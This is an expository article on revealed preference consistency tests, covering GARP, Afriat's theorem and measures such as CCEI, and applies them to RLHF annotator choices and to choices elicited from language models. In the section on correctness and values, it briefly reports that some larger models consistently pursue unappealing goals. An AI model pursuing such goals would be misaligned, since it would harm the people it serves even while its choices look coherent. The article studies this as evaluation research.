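# Revealed preference consistency tests for human feedback and language model choices

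## Inferring preferences from choices, for people and for language models

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics that infers what people prefer from what they choose. Much of it consists of consistency tests, which check whether a single ranking of the options could have produced all of a person's recorded choices. Economists built these tests for shoppers, whose preferences they could only infer from purchases.

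Researchers can apply consistency tests to two newer kinds of choice. Companies that build language models pay people to compare model outputs, then train their models on those judgments. Other researchers give choices to the language models themselves and look for preferences in the answers. In both cases, people treat the choices as evidence of an underlying preference, and a consistency test is one way to check whether the choices support that inference.

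### What a choice reveals

If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when another was available, perhaps because the other cost less, economists infer that the consumer prefers the bundle they bought. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, call this the main principle of the field. The inference only works if the other option was available. If someone buys tea in a shop with no coffee, we can't infer that they prefer tea to coffee. For purchases, economists describe what was available with a budget set, which contains all the bundles a chooser can afford at given prices and income.

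A utility function represents a ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to more preferred options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), any rescaling that keeps the order works equally well. For example, if someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 5 and −40. "Maximizing utility" therefore means choosing the highest-ranked option available, and doesn't imply pleasure or conscious calculation. Rationalizing a set of choices means finding a utility function under which every observed choice was the best one available.

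A single choice can always be rationalized, because some ranking of the options puts it on top. Two choices together may not fit any ranking. Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and a shopper with $10 buys two apples and four bananas. The next week the prices swap, and the same shopper spends $10 on four apples and two bananas. In the first week, the apple-heavy basket would have cost only $8, and in the second week, the banana-heavy basket would have cost only $8. The shopper has therefore chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, and no single ranking allows both choices.

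The argument needs the assumption, usual in economics, that more is better. Without it, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a constant utility function fits any data, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles can never choose wrongly. In the first week, the shopper could have bought the apple-heavy basket and spent the spare $2 on two more apples, but chose the banana-heavy basket instead. The banana-heavy basket must therefore rank at least as high as the enlarged apple-heavy one, which ranks above the plain one because it contains more. The same reasoning applied to the second week ranks the apple-heavy basket above the banana-heavy one, which contradicts the first ranking.

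*New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) gives a sharper example with two purchases. Each purchase alone fits even a very narrow theory, in which the consumer values both goods on the same scale, with diminishing returns, and so never buys more of the more expensive good. But no utility function fits both purchases, an inconsistency that can be found only by examining them together.

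The conflict can also arise across a longer chain of choices. If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no two of those choices contradict each other, but together they form a preference cycle. No utility function can fit them, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles in budget data. Testing for GARP also requires assuming that the ranking stayed the same while the choices were being made. A shopper who stopped liking bananas between the two weeks would fail in the same way as one whose preferences were inconsistent all along.

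### From Samuelson to Varian

Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and that social scientists should limit themselves to comparisons of better and worse. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and to define preference through choice, with no reference to mental states. His weak axiom forbids the contradiction between the two fruit baskets. A consumer who has revealed a preference for one bundle over another must not later reveal the opposite preference.

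Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban to chains of any length in 1950 and showed that the resulting strong axiom was the most demanding consistency test that utility maximization could justify. But as Demuynck and Hjertstrand note, both men assumed that an economist could see a consumer's entire demand function, which is what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Real data contain only a finite list of purchases. Sydney Afriat took up that case in 1967 and proved that a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition holds exactly when some utility function fits the list. In 1982 Hal Varian gave a complete and more transparent proof, named the condition GARP, and supplied a fast algorithm for checking it on any list of prices and purchases.

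The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson's plan to do without the mind, and that most now seem to read preferences as psychological states of some kind. It adds that philosophers still argue over whether the economist's concept is the everyday mental one or a separate theoretical one. The disagreement matters more for language models than for shoppers, since few people doubt that shoppers want things. On the 1938 view, a model whose choices fit a ranking has preferences by definition, but on the psychological view the fit is at best evidence, and one has to say what else would count.

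### Human feedback as choice data

Developers collect human choices on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made language models into usable assistants. They start with a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. These answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single right answer to write down. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so in the next stage, people called annotators compare answers.

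Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow one such comparison through the process. The comparison comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The question was whether the model knew who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, gave only the name Jacob Zuma. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting record contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

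Developers use many such records to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator picks one answer over the other. In the last stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because otherwise it may learn to give answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the same records.

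All of this treats the annotator's click as a noisy measurement of something real, which in Liu and colleagues' statistical account is a hidden score for each answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind this approach: each annotator has a preference between the answers, the task captures that preference, and pooling the verdicts of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. While other researchers have challenged the third assumption, Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, arguing that there is little point in working out how to combine preferences before checking that the data contain any.

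They expect the assumptions to hold tolerably well where annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, already have a view that persists over time, and use an interface that does not distort it. The South African question probably meets these conditions, since one of the answers is out of date. Two interchangeable replies to a greeting probably do not, because the annotator has no reason to care which is better but must choose anyway. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion on the question a non-attitude. Contested advice and questions of political neutrality fall somewhere in between. On these, an annotator may form a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and might form a different one next week.

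The resulting records look alike whether the annotator cared deeply or was clicking through to the end of a shift. Each has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. As with the shopper, a single record cannot be inconsistent, so it cannot show which kind of annotator produced it. An auditor needs several choices by the same person that could contradict one another.

Even then, consistency checks miss some failures. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". The first annotator may give the same verdicts every time and pass every check. The preference is genuine, but it is about something other than what the developer meant to measure.

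### Choices put to language models

Researchers obtain choices from a language model in two main ways. The simpler is a forced choice, in which the prompt describes two options, such as two possible outcomes in the world, and the model must name one. Repeating this over many pairs from the same list produces a set of comparisons that can contain cycles.

The other is a budget allocation, which gives the model the same task as the economist's shopper. The prompt might give the model $100 to spend on rice at $2 a kilo and beans at $4, and ask how much of each to buy. The experimenter then changes the prices and the budget and asks again. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests groceries, retirement portfolios and the division of working time between tasks as settings. A budget question is harder to pose clearly than a forced choice between two options, but each answer gives more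 information because it compares the chosen bundle with everything else the budget would have covered.

Language models are in some respects ideal subjects for consistency tests. The number of choices needed for a thorough test grows quickly, and human volunteers get tired. Andrews points out that an experimenter can generate synthetic problems and collect a model's responses cheaply and in large numbers. The experimenter also does not need an answer key, because the test only compares the model's choices with each other.

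With a language model, it is much less clear who the chooser is. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the classical theory presumes one agent facing explicit budgets, whereas a test of a language model replaces the budget with a prompt and the purchase with generated text. The same model can answer as a frugal student in one prompt and as a fund manager in the next, and there is no reason to expect the two roles to have the same preferences. Andrews's remedy is to fix a role for each batch of questions and test for consistency only within that batch. This is sensible, but a pass then shows only that the model is consistent in that role. Whether the result carries over to other roles has to be tested separately.

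The human and machine cases also overlap, because some developers have a language model do the comparing in place of some or all of the human annotators. The preferences in such data come from the labeling model's training or from written principles that its developer chose and, as Rawat notes, no longer trace back to a sample of people. An audit of this feedback tests both a language model's choices and a reward model's training data.

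### Correctness, agreement and good values

It is easy to hear "consistent" as a general compliment, and people confuse it with at least three other things.

Consistent choices can still be incorrect. Suppose an annotator believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa and prefers every answer that names him to every answer that does not. These choices can fit a ranking without any cycles, even though the ranking is wrong. A better-informed annotator who hurries may produce a cycle or two and still be right most of the time.

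Agreement between annotators is different from the consistency of each one. If one annotator always picks the shorter of two answers and another always picks the longer, both are consistent, but they will disagree about nearly everything. Pooling annotators' choices can even create inconsistency that no individual has. If three annotators rank three answers from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. A cycle in pooled data therefore does not show that any annotator was careless, and an auditor who wants to assess annotators has to test each one separately.

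A model can pass a consistency test and still have bad values. For example, a model that always used a charity's budget to buy as much furniture for the director's office as possible, whatever the prices, would pass a budget test perfectly. Andrews, who favors such tests and proposes to train models on them, writes that a model may act on a well-defined set of beliefs and goals and that "both could be terrible". According to Andrews, Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models largely satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk but sometimes also show unappealing goals.

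One remaining practical question is whether developers can use consistency tests to audit annotators before training a reward model, and so find verdicts that don't reflect a preference. Another is whether the tests can show that a language model has stable preferences at all, a question rarely asked about people. Rawat is cautious on this second question because results so far vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject of the choice. He would use the tests as diagnostics of a trained system, but would not treat a pass as evidence that the model has the kind of stable utility function that welfare economists attribute to people.

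## GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on rice and beans. In week 1, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans, or (2, 4) for short. In week 2, the prices are $2 and $1, and the shopper buys (4.5, 1). In week 3, both cost $1, and the shopper buys (5, 5). To test whether a single ranking could have produced these purchases, an economist works out what each bundle would have cost in each week:

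| Prices of rice and beans | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4.5, 1) | Cost of (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: $1 and $2 | $10 | $6.50 | $15 |
| Week 2: $2 and $1 | $8 | $10 | $15 |
| Week 3: $1 and $1 | $6 | $5.50 | $10 |

The $10 entries are the costs of the bundles the shopper actually bought. Any smaller number in the same row is the cost of a bundle the shopper could have bought with money left over.

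### What prices add to a choice

A single purchase gives many comparisons, because the chosen bundle ranks at least as high as every other bundle in the budget set. In week 3, the shopper could have bought any mixture of rice and beans weighing up to 10 kilos. The shopper chose (5, 5), so that bundle ranks at least as high as (2, 4), (4.5, 1), (0, 10) and infinitely many others, most of which never appear in the data.

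Prices also determine which comparisons are impossible. In weeks 1 and 2, (5, 5) cost $15, so we can't tell from those weeks whether the shopper would have liked it.

Let xₜ be the bundle that the shopper bought in week t, and let pₜ be that week's prices. The table lists the values of pₜ·xₛ, the cost of week s's bundle at week t's prices. The shopper has a direct revealed preference for xₜ over xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning that the shopper chose xₜ when xₛ cost no more. The preference is strict if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ, because the shopper could then have bought xₛ plus a little more of everything, and still chose xₜ.

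Revealed preferences can also form chains. If the shopper directly reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C, then A must rank at least as high as C, even if the shopper never bought A when C was affordable. Economists call this an indirect revealed preference for A over C.

### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), two different bundles cannot each be directly revealed preferred to the other. Weeks 1 and 2 violate WARP. In week 1, the shopper chose (2, 4) over (4.5, 1), which cost $6.50, and in week 2 chose (4.5, 1) over (2, 4), which cost $8. This shopper bought mostly beans when beans were expensive and mostly rice when rice was expensive. Week 3 is consistent with each of the other weeks, because it reveals a preference for (5, 5) over both other bundles and the shopper never turned (5, 5) down.

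The strong axiom (SARP) extends the ban to chains. To see why this matters, we need a third good. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, give an example with three purchases:

| Purchase | Prices | Chosen bundle |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 5) | (4, 1, 1) |
| B | (5, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| C | (1, 5, 4) | (1, 1, 4) |

A consumer buys bundles A, B and C at three different sets of prices, spending $22 each time. At the prices when the consumer chose A, B would have cost $13 and C $25. Choosing A therefore reveals a strict preference for A over B, but it doesn't show whether the consumer prefers A to C, because C cost more than $22. The other two choices similarly reveal strict preferences for B over C and for C over A. No two choices contradict each other, so they satisfy WARP, but the three preferences form a cycle, which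 violates SARP.

SARP is too strict about ties, which it treats as contradictions. Suppose rice and beans both cost $1 for two weeks, and the shopper buys (4, 6) in the first week and (6, 4) in the second. Each bundle is directly revealed preferred to the other, so the purchases violate both WARP and SARP. But a shopper who likes the two bundles equally could have made these purchases, and the generalized axiom (GARP) allows them. It requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, the shopper never chose B when A was strictly cheaper. A cycle violates GARP only if at least one of its links is strict.

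| Purchases | WARP | SARP | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The three-good cycle | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The tie between (4, 6) and (6, 4) | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Dziewulski and colleagues explain that SARP is the right condition for testing whether choices fit a utility function with exactly one best bundle in every budget, and that GARP is the right one if several bundles may tie for best.

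With only two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough to detect any inconsistency. A shopper who satisfies WARP also satisfies SARP, and any violation of GARP includes a contradiction between two purchases. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods, so any inconsistency in a set of the model's choices must appear in some pair. Longer cycles without a contradictory pair can occur only with three or more goods.

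People seem to make such cycles. Aguiar and colleagues report that economists routinely find violations of GARP in the laboratory and in household spending, but don't routinely find contradictions between two purchases. They also describe the kind of chooser who avoids these contradictions but still makes longer cycles. Such a chooser can give each pair of bundles a number that indicates which is better, but can't give each bundle its own score. One interpretation is that the person has several "selves" who vote on each comparison, which can produce cycles just as majority voting among annotators can.

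### Afriat's theorem

If more is better, a utility maximizer must satisfy GARP, because a cycle with a strict link would give a bundle more utility than itself. Afriat proved that the converse also holds. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the following four statements are equivalent:

1. Some utility function rationalizes the purchases, and for every bundle there is a better one nearby.
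2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the purchases.

A concave function has diminishing or constant returns. If it is smooth, its graph never rises above a line that touches it.

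In the third statement's inequalities, uₜ is the utility of the bundle in purchase t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar at that point. The product pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s costs than bundle t at t's prices, and it is negative if s is cheaper. The difference in utility, uₛ − uₜ, can't exceed this difference in cost multiplied by λₜ.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows where this limit comes from when the utility function is smooth and concave. If the shopper has chosen the best affordable bundle, an extra dollar must add the same utility, λₜ, whether it goes on rice or beans. Otherwise, the shopper could do better by moving money from one to the other. Since the function is concave, utility can't rise by more than λₜ per extra dollar further from the chosen bundle.

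In weeks 1 and 2, the shopper's second bundle was $3.50 cheaper than the first at week 1's prices, and the first was $2 cheaper than the second at week 2's prices. The two inequalities are

u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3.5λ₁

u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂

Adding the two inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves 0 ≤ −3.5λ₁ − 2λ₂. Both λs are positive, so the right-hand side is negative and the inequality cannot hold. No utility function of any shape fits these two purchases.

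Weeks 1 and 3 are different. The third bundle cost $5 more than the first at week 1's prices, while the first cost $4 less than the third at week 3's prices. This gives

u₃ − u₁ ≤ 5λ₁

u₁ − u₃ ≤ −4λ₃

These inequalities require u₃ to exceed u₁ by at least 4λ₃ and at most 5λ₁. One solution is u₁ = 0, u₃ = 4 and λ₁ = λ₃ = 1.

Because the four statements are equivalent, GARP captures everything utility maximization implies about a list of purchases. Andrews considers this the main attraction of such theorems for testing AI systems. If a model's choices satisfy GARP, no other test of the same choices could show that the model wasn't maximizing some utility function.

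### Building the utility function

If the inequalities have a solution, Afriat's construction turns it into a utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all purchases t.

With the solution for weeks 1 and 3, the utility of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans is the smaller of r + 2b − 10 and r + b − 6. Each kilo of rice adds 1, and each kilo of beans adds 2 up to the fourth kilo and 1 after that. In week 1, beans cost twice as much as rice and added twice as much utility up to the fourth kilo, so buying 4 kilos of beans and spending the rest on rice gave the highest utility the shopper could afford, as did (10, 0). In week 3, both goods cost $1, so the shopper should have bought at least 4 kilos of beans, and (5, 5) does that.

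The construction works for any solution to Afriat's inequalities, which ensure that each purchased bundle xₜ has utility exactly uₜ. Any other bundle the shopper could have afforded in week t costs no more than xₜ at that week's prices, so the calculation for purchase t gives at most uₜ. The bundle's utility is the smallest of the results for all purchases, so it is also at most uₜ, and the shopper could not have afforded a bundle with higher utility than xₜ that week.

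### Why GARP guarantees a solution

The hard part of the theorem is showing that the inequalities have a solution whenever the purchases satisfy GARP. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) gives a short argument for the case without ties, where no other bundle costs exactly as much as the one the shopper bought.

The first step is to find a purchase at whose prices no other bundle on the list would have been cheaper. GARP ensures that there is one. Otherwise, for each purchase, some other bundle would have been cheaper at the same prices. We could then move from any bundle to one that was cheaper when the shopper bought the first, and repeat this from each new bundle. Because the list is finite, we would eventually return to a bundle we had already visited, completing a cycle of strict preferences, which GARP forbids.

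Let n be this purchase, and suppose the inequalities for the remaining purchases have a solution. We can add n back by choosing uₙ low enough that uₙ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₙ − xₜ) for every other purchase t. The only inequalities left are uₛ ≤ uₙ + λₙ pₙ·(xₛ − xₙ) for every other purchase s. Every other bundle costs more than xₙ at n's prices, so pₙ·(xₛ − xₙ) is positive, and a large enough λₙ satisfies them all. The inequalities for a single purchase always have a solution, so we can build a solution for the full list by adding the other purchases one at a time.

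For weeks 1 and 3, we set aside the purchase from week 1, when (5, 5) was too expensive. We start with u₃ = 4 and λ₃ = 1. The first step requires u₁ ≤ 4 − 4, so u₁ = 0 works. The second requires 4 ≤ 0 + 5λ₁, which λ₁ = 1 satisfies. For weeks 1 and 2, the procedure can't begin because in each week the other bundle was cheaper.

Ties need more care because increasing λₙ has no effect on an inequality in which the cost difference is zero. Fostel and colleagues handle ties by adjusting the cost differences among the remaining purchases before solving for those purchases, so that the solution already allows for the tie.

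The λs matter because a dollar can be worth more at one purchase than at another. Suppose bundle A was $4 cheaper than bundle B when the shopper bought B, and B was $2 more expensive than A when the shopper bought A. These purchases satisfy GARP because B was unaffordable when the shopper chose A. But Afriat's inequalities require B's utility to exceed A's by at least 4λ_B and at most 2λ_A, which is impossible if the two λs are equal. They have a solution only if an extra dollar was worth at least twice as much when the shopper bought A as when they bought B, perhaps because the shopper had less money then. Requiring equal λs would therefore reject some shoppers who were maximizing utility.

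### Running the test

Checking every possible cycle is hopeless for all but the shortest lists. Among 25 purchases, there are more than 10²⁴ possible cycles. The standard algorithm avoids this with three steps:

1. Build a table with a row and a column for each purchase. Mark the entry in row t and column s if xₛ cost no more than xₜ at week t's prices.
2. Extend the table to include chains. For each bundle K, look for pairs where A has a mark against K and K has a mark against B, and mark A against B as well. The result is called the transitive closure.
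3. Look for a strict reversal, which is a pair where A has a mark against B but the shopper chose B when A was strictly cheaper. If there is one, the purchases violate GARP.

In the rice and beans example, the first step marks week 1 as revealed preferred to week 2, week 2 to week 1, and week 3 to both. The third step then finds the contradiction between weeks 1 and 2. In the three-good example, the first step marks only three preferences, A over B, B over C, and C over A. The second step adds A over C, which follows from the first two. The consumer chose C when A was strictly cheaper, so this violates GARP.

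The second step takes the longest. With n purchases, it considers n possible intermediate bundles for each of n² pairs, so the running time grows with n³. That means 15,625 simple checks for 25 purchases and a billion for 1,000, which an ordinary computer can still manage. Free software is available, and R Documentation's *checkGarp* page describes one function that uses this method.

Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma (2012) found a faster algorithm, whose running time grows only with n². It sorts the bundles into groups in which every bundle is revealed preferred to every other, directly or through a chain. The purchases violate GARP exactly when some group contains a strict direct preference. In the example, weeks 1 and 2 form a group with a strict preference inside it, and week 3 is on its own. Talla Nobibon and colleagues also proved that no algorithm's running time can grow more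 slowly than n log n.

An economist who wants a utility function as well as a test result can solve Afriat's inequalities directly. They are linear in the us and λs, so standard linear programming software can either find a solution or establish that there is none. Such software can't handle the requirement that each λ be strictly greater than zero, so Krishnamurthy requires each λ to be at least 1 instead. This doesn't exclude any data that satisfied the original inequalities, because multiplying every u and λ in a solution by the same positive number gives another solution.

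### Many utility functions fit the same purchases

If a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits them, but it doesn't identify the shopper's own. Some of the functions that fit only rescale the same ranking, which is harmless, but functions with different rankings can also fit the same purchases.

Weeks 1 and 3 illustrate this, because their inequalities have another solution, u₁ = 0, u₃ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₃ = ½. The resulting utility is the smaller of r + 2b − 10 and (r + b)/2 − 3. Both utility functions fit the two purchases perfectly, but they rank 12 kilos of rice alone and 9 kilos of beans alone differently. The first gives the rice 2 and the beans 3, while the second gives the rice 2 and the beans 1.5.

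Sometimes a shopper's choices don't determine even the order of the purchased bundles. Suppose a shopper buys (6, 2) when rice costs $1 and beans $2, and (2, 6) when the prices are reversed. These choices are sensible, but each bundle would have cost $14 at the other's prices, more than the $10 the shopper spent, so the shopper never passed up one for the other. Afriat's inequalities therefore have some solutions that rank (6, 2) higher and others that rank (2, 6) higher. Fostel and colleagues show that if no purchased bundle in a list of any length was affordable when the shopper bought another, an economist can construct a utility function that fits the choices and ranks the bundles in any order. They warn against reading too much into the utility function that the theorem supplies.

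More data may not narrow the possible preference rankings to one. De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, extended Afriat's theorem to infinite lists of purchases, using a weaker axiom that forbids only cycles in which every link is strict. They found that different rankings can fit the same list even when any further observation would create such a cycle.

Still, the purchases limit what a consistent shopper can buy next. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, used this to forecast demand without assuming a formula for the utility function. The method finds the bundles that would satisfy GARP if the shopper bought them at the new prices. Suppose we had seen only weeks 1 and 3 and wanted to predict week 2. The shopper could have bought (2, 4) for $8 in week 2, so whatever they bought for $10 must rank above (2, 4). The $10 bundle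 must therefore have been unaffordable in week 1, or they would have bought it then instead. This rules out any bundle that cost $10 in week 2 and contained 3⅓ kilos of rice or more. Buying (3, 4) would have been consistent, but the shopper bought 4.5 kilos of rice.

### Concavity costs nothing on ordinary budgets

The fourth statement of Afriat's theorem includes concavity, or diminishing returns, and the first does not, but the two are equivalent. Therefore, no finite list of purchases at fixed prices can show that a shopper's preferences lack diminishing returns. Echenique notes that assuming a concave utility function has the same empirical content as an assumption that seems much less demanding.

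For example, suppose two shoppers buy rice and beans. The first values only the total weight, so their utility is r + b, which is concave. The second prefers a lot of one good to a mixture, with utility r² + b², which isn't concave. When one good is cheaper, both shoppers spend all their money on it. When the prices are equal, the second shopper buys only rice or only beans, and the first is happy with either. The first shopper's utility function therefore fits everything the second shopper buys, even though the second dislikes mixtures.

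The result depends on each kilo costing the same as the last. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) test for convex preferences under other kinds of pricing. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them, which is true for any concave utility function. For example, a shop might discount mixtures so that $10 buys (10, 0), (0, 10) or (6, 6). If the second shopper takes (10, 0) one week and (0, 10) the next, both bundles must rank at least as high as (6, 6). With convex preferences, the halfway point (5, 5) would also have to rank at least as high as (6, 6), which is impossible if more is better. The purchases therefore fit a utility function, but only one with non-convex preferences.

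Quah and Tang also show that convexity still adds no testable restriction for some unusual budgets, including those created by ordinary quantity discounts on a single good. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) explains another exception to Afriat's result: for infinite lists of observations, GARP still guarantees a utility function but no longer guarantees that it is concave.

Unlike concavity, smoothness can be tested on ordinary budgets. Dziewulski and colleagues consider a shopper who buys the same mixed bundle at two different price ratios. These purchases satisfy SARP and GARP, but any utility function that fits them must have a kink at that bundle.

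### Without "more is better", every list passes

Afriat's theorem requires local nonsatiation, which means that for every bundle, there is a better one nearby. This is slightly weaker than assuming that more is always better, but it still rules out the constant utility function, which would otherwise fit any list of purchases.

The assumption enters Afriat's inequalities as the requirement that every λ be positive, which means that an extra dollar is always worth something. Without this requirement, we could set every λ to zero and every u to the same number. Each inequality would become 0 ≤ 0, and any data would pass, even weeks 1 and 2.

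The assumption also implies that the shopper spends the whole budget, since any money left over could have bought something better. This can fail when goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who buys one unit of good A when A costs $3 and B costs $2, and one unit of B when the prices are reversed. The consumer passes over the cheaper good each time, so the purchases violate GARP. But if the consumer has $3 and cares only about the number of units, both choices are optimal, because $3 buys only one unit of either good and the dollar saved by choosing the cheaper one would buy nothing.

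The problem disappears if the consumer can spend the leftover dollar on something divisible that they value, even if the economist never observes that purchase. Wasting the dollar on the more expensive good would then mean giving up something they want. An experimenter who offers only whole units therefore has to make unspent money worth keeping, or a violation of GARP may result from rounding.

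## Measuring how far choices fall short of consistency

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. A shopper who contradicts an earlier choice once, over two cents, gets the same result as one who does it every week over several dollars. Longer records are more likely to fail, because each extra purchase is another chance for a contradiction. Annotators misclick, and a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so either may fail an exact test for trivial reasons.

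Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that exact maximization isn't a very interesting hypothesis, since consumers are very unlikely to achieve it. Economists usually want to know whether maximization is a reasonable description of what someone does, and for most purposes nearly optimal behavior is just as good as optimal behavior.

Some economists in the 1980s and 1990s measured inconsistency by counting the contradictions between choices, according to *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. But a count gives a two-cent contradiction the same weight as a two-dollar one, and a single odd purchase can contradict many sensible ones, which raises the count. Most indices economists now use account for the money involved.

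In the rice and beans example, only weeks 1 and 2 conflict. The shopper spent $10 each week, but the other week's bundle would have cost $6.50 in week 1 and $8 in week 2.

### The critical cost efficiency index

Afriat's solution, from the early 1970s, was to ignore close comparisons. If a shopper spends $10 on one bundle when another costs $9.90, we can't be very sure they prefer the first, because they may not have noticed or cared about the ten cents. If the other bundle costs $5, we can be more confident.

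To make this precise, choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ. At e = 0.9, for example, the shopper has passed up a bundle only if it cost at most 90% of what they spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and at e = 0 none are left, so any purchases pass. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP:

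CCEI = sup{e : the purchases satisfy GARP at level e}

In the example, the rejected bundles cost 65% of the budget in week 1 and 80% in week 2. The cycle lasts as long as both comparisons count, and the week 2 comparison drops out once e falls below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. The definition uses "sup" because the purchases still fail at exactly 0.8 and pass at any lower value. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, notes that this happens frequently.

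Afriat's theorem carries over to this relaxed test. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a proof that purchases pass at level e exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ with

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − e xₜ)

for every pair. At e = 0.79, the inequalities for weeks 1 and 2 are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −1.4λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 0.1λ₂. One solution is u₁ = 1.4, u₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 14. It ranks week 1's bundle higher, so it treats week 2 as the mistake, which is the cheaper of the two ways to explain the contradiction. At e = 0.799, λ₂ would have to be at least 149 times λ₁, and at e = 0.8 there is no solution at all.

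### Four other indices

The CCEI is a single number for the whole list, and Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, objected that it gives little information about which purchases caused the trouble. The Varian index uses a separate eₜ for each purchase and keeps all of them as close to 1 as possible. One version minimizes

Σ(1 − eₜ)²

over all the lists of eₜ that satisfy GARP, and another minimizes the plain sum of 1 − eₜ. For the example, both versions leave weeks 1 and 3 alone and lower week 2 to 0.8. The average of 1, 0.8 and 1 is about 0.933. Minimizing the largest value of 1 − eₜ instead, as Cherchye and colleagues point out, gives the CCEI again.

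The Houtman–Maks index, from 1985, is the share of purchases in the largest group that satisfies GARP. This amounts to restricting each eₜ to 0 or 1, so each purchase either counts in full or is dropped. Dropping either week 1 or week 2 removes the contradiction, so the index is 2/3. Varian disliked the index because it discards a purchase even if the violation is tiny.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured how much money someone could extract from an inconsistent consumer. A consumer whose purchases form a cycle could have bought the same bundles for less by switching the occasions on which they bought them, as *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) explains. Buying (4.5, 1) in week 1 and (2, 4) in week 2 would have cost $6.50 + $8 = $14.50 instead of $20. A trader who could buy each bundle at the lower price and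 sell it to the shopper at the higher one would make the difference, $5.50. For a cycle in which each purchase is revealed preferred to the next, and the last to the first, the money pump index is

Σ pₜ·(xₜ − xₜ₊₁) / Σ pₜ·xₜ

which here is 5.5/20 = 0.275. A list of purchases can contain many cycles, and Echenique, Lee and Shum suggested reporting the mean or median across them. In household food purchases, they found many violations, but most had a small index. Allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

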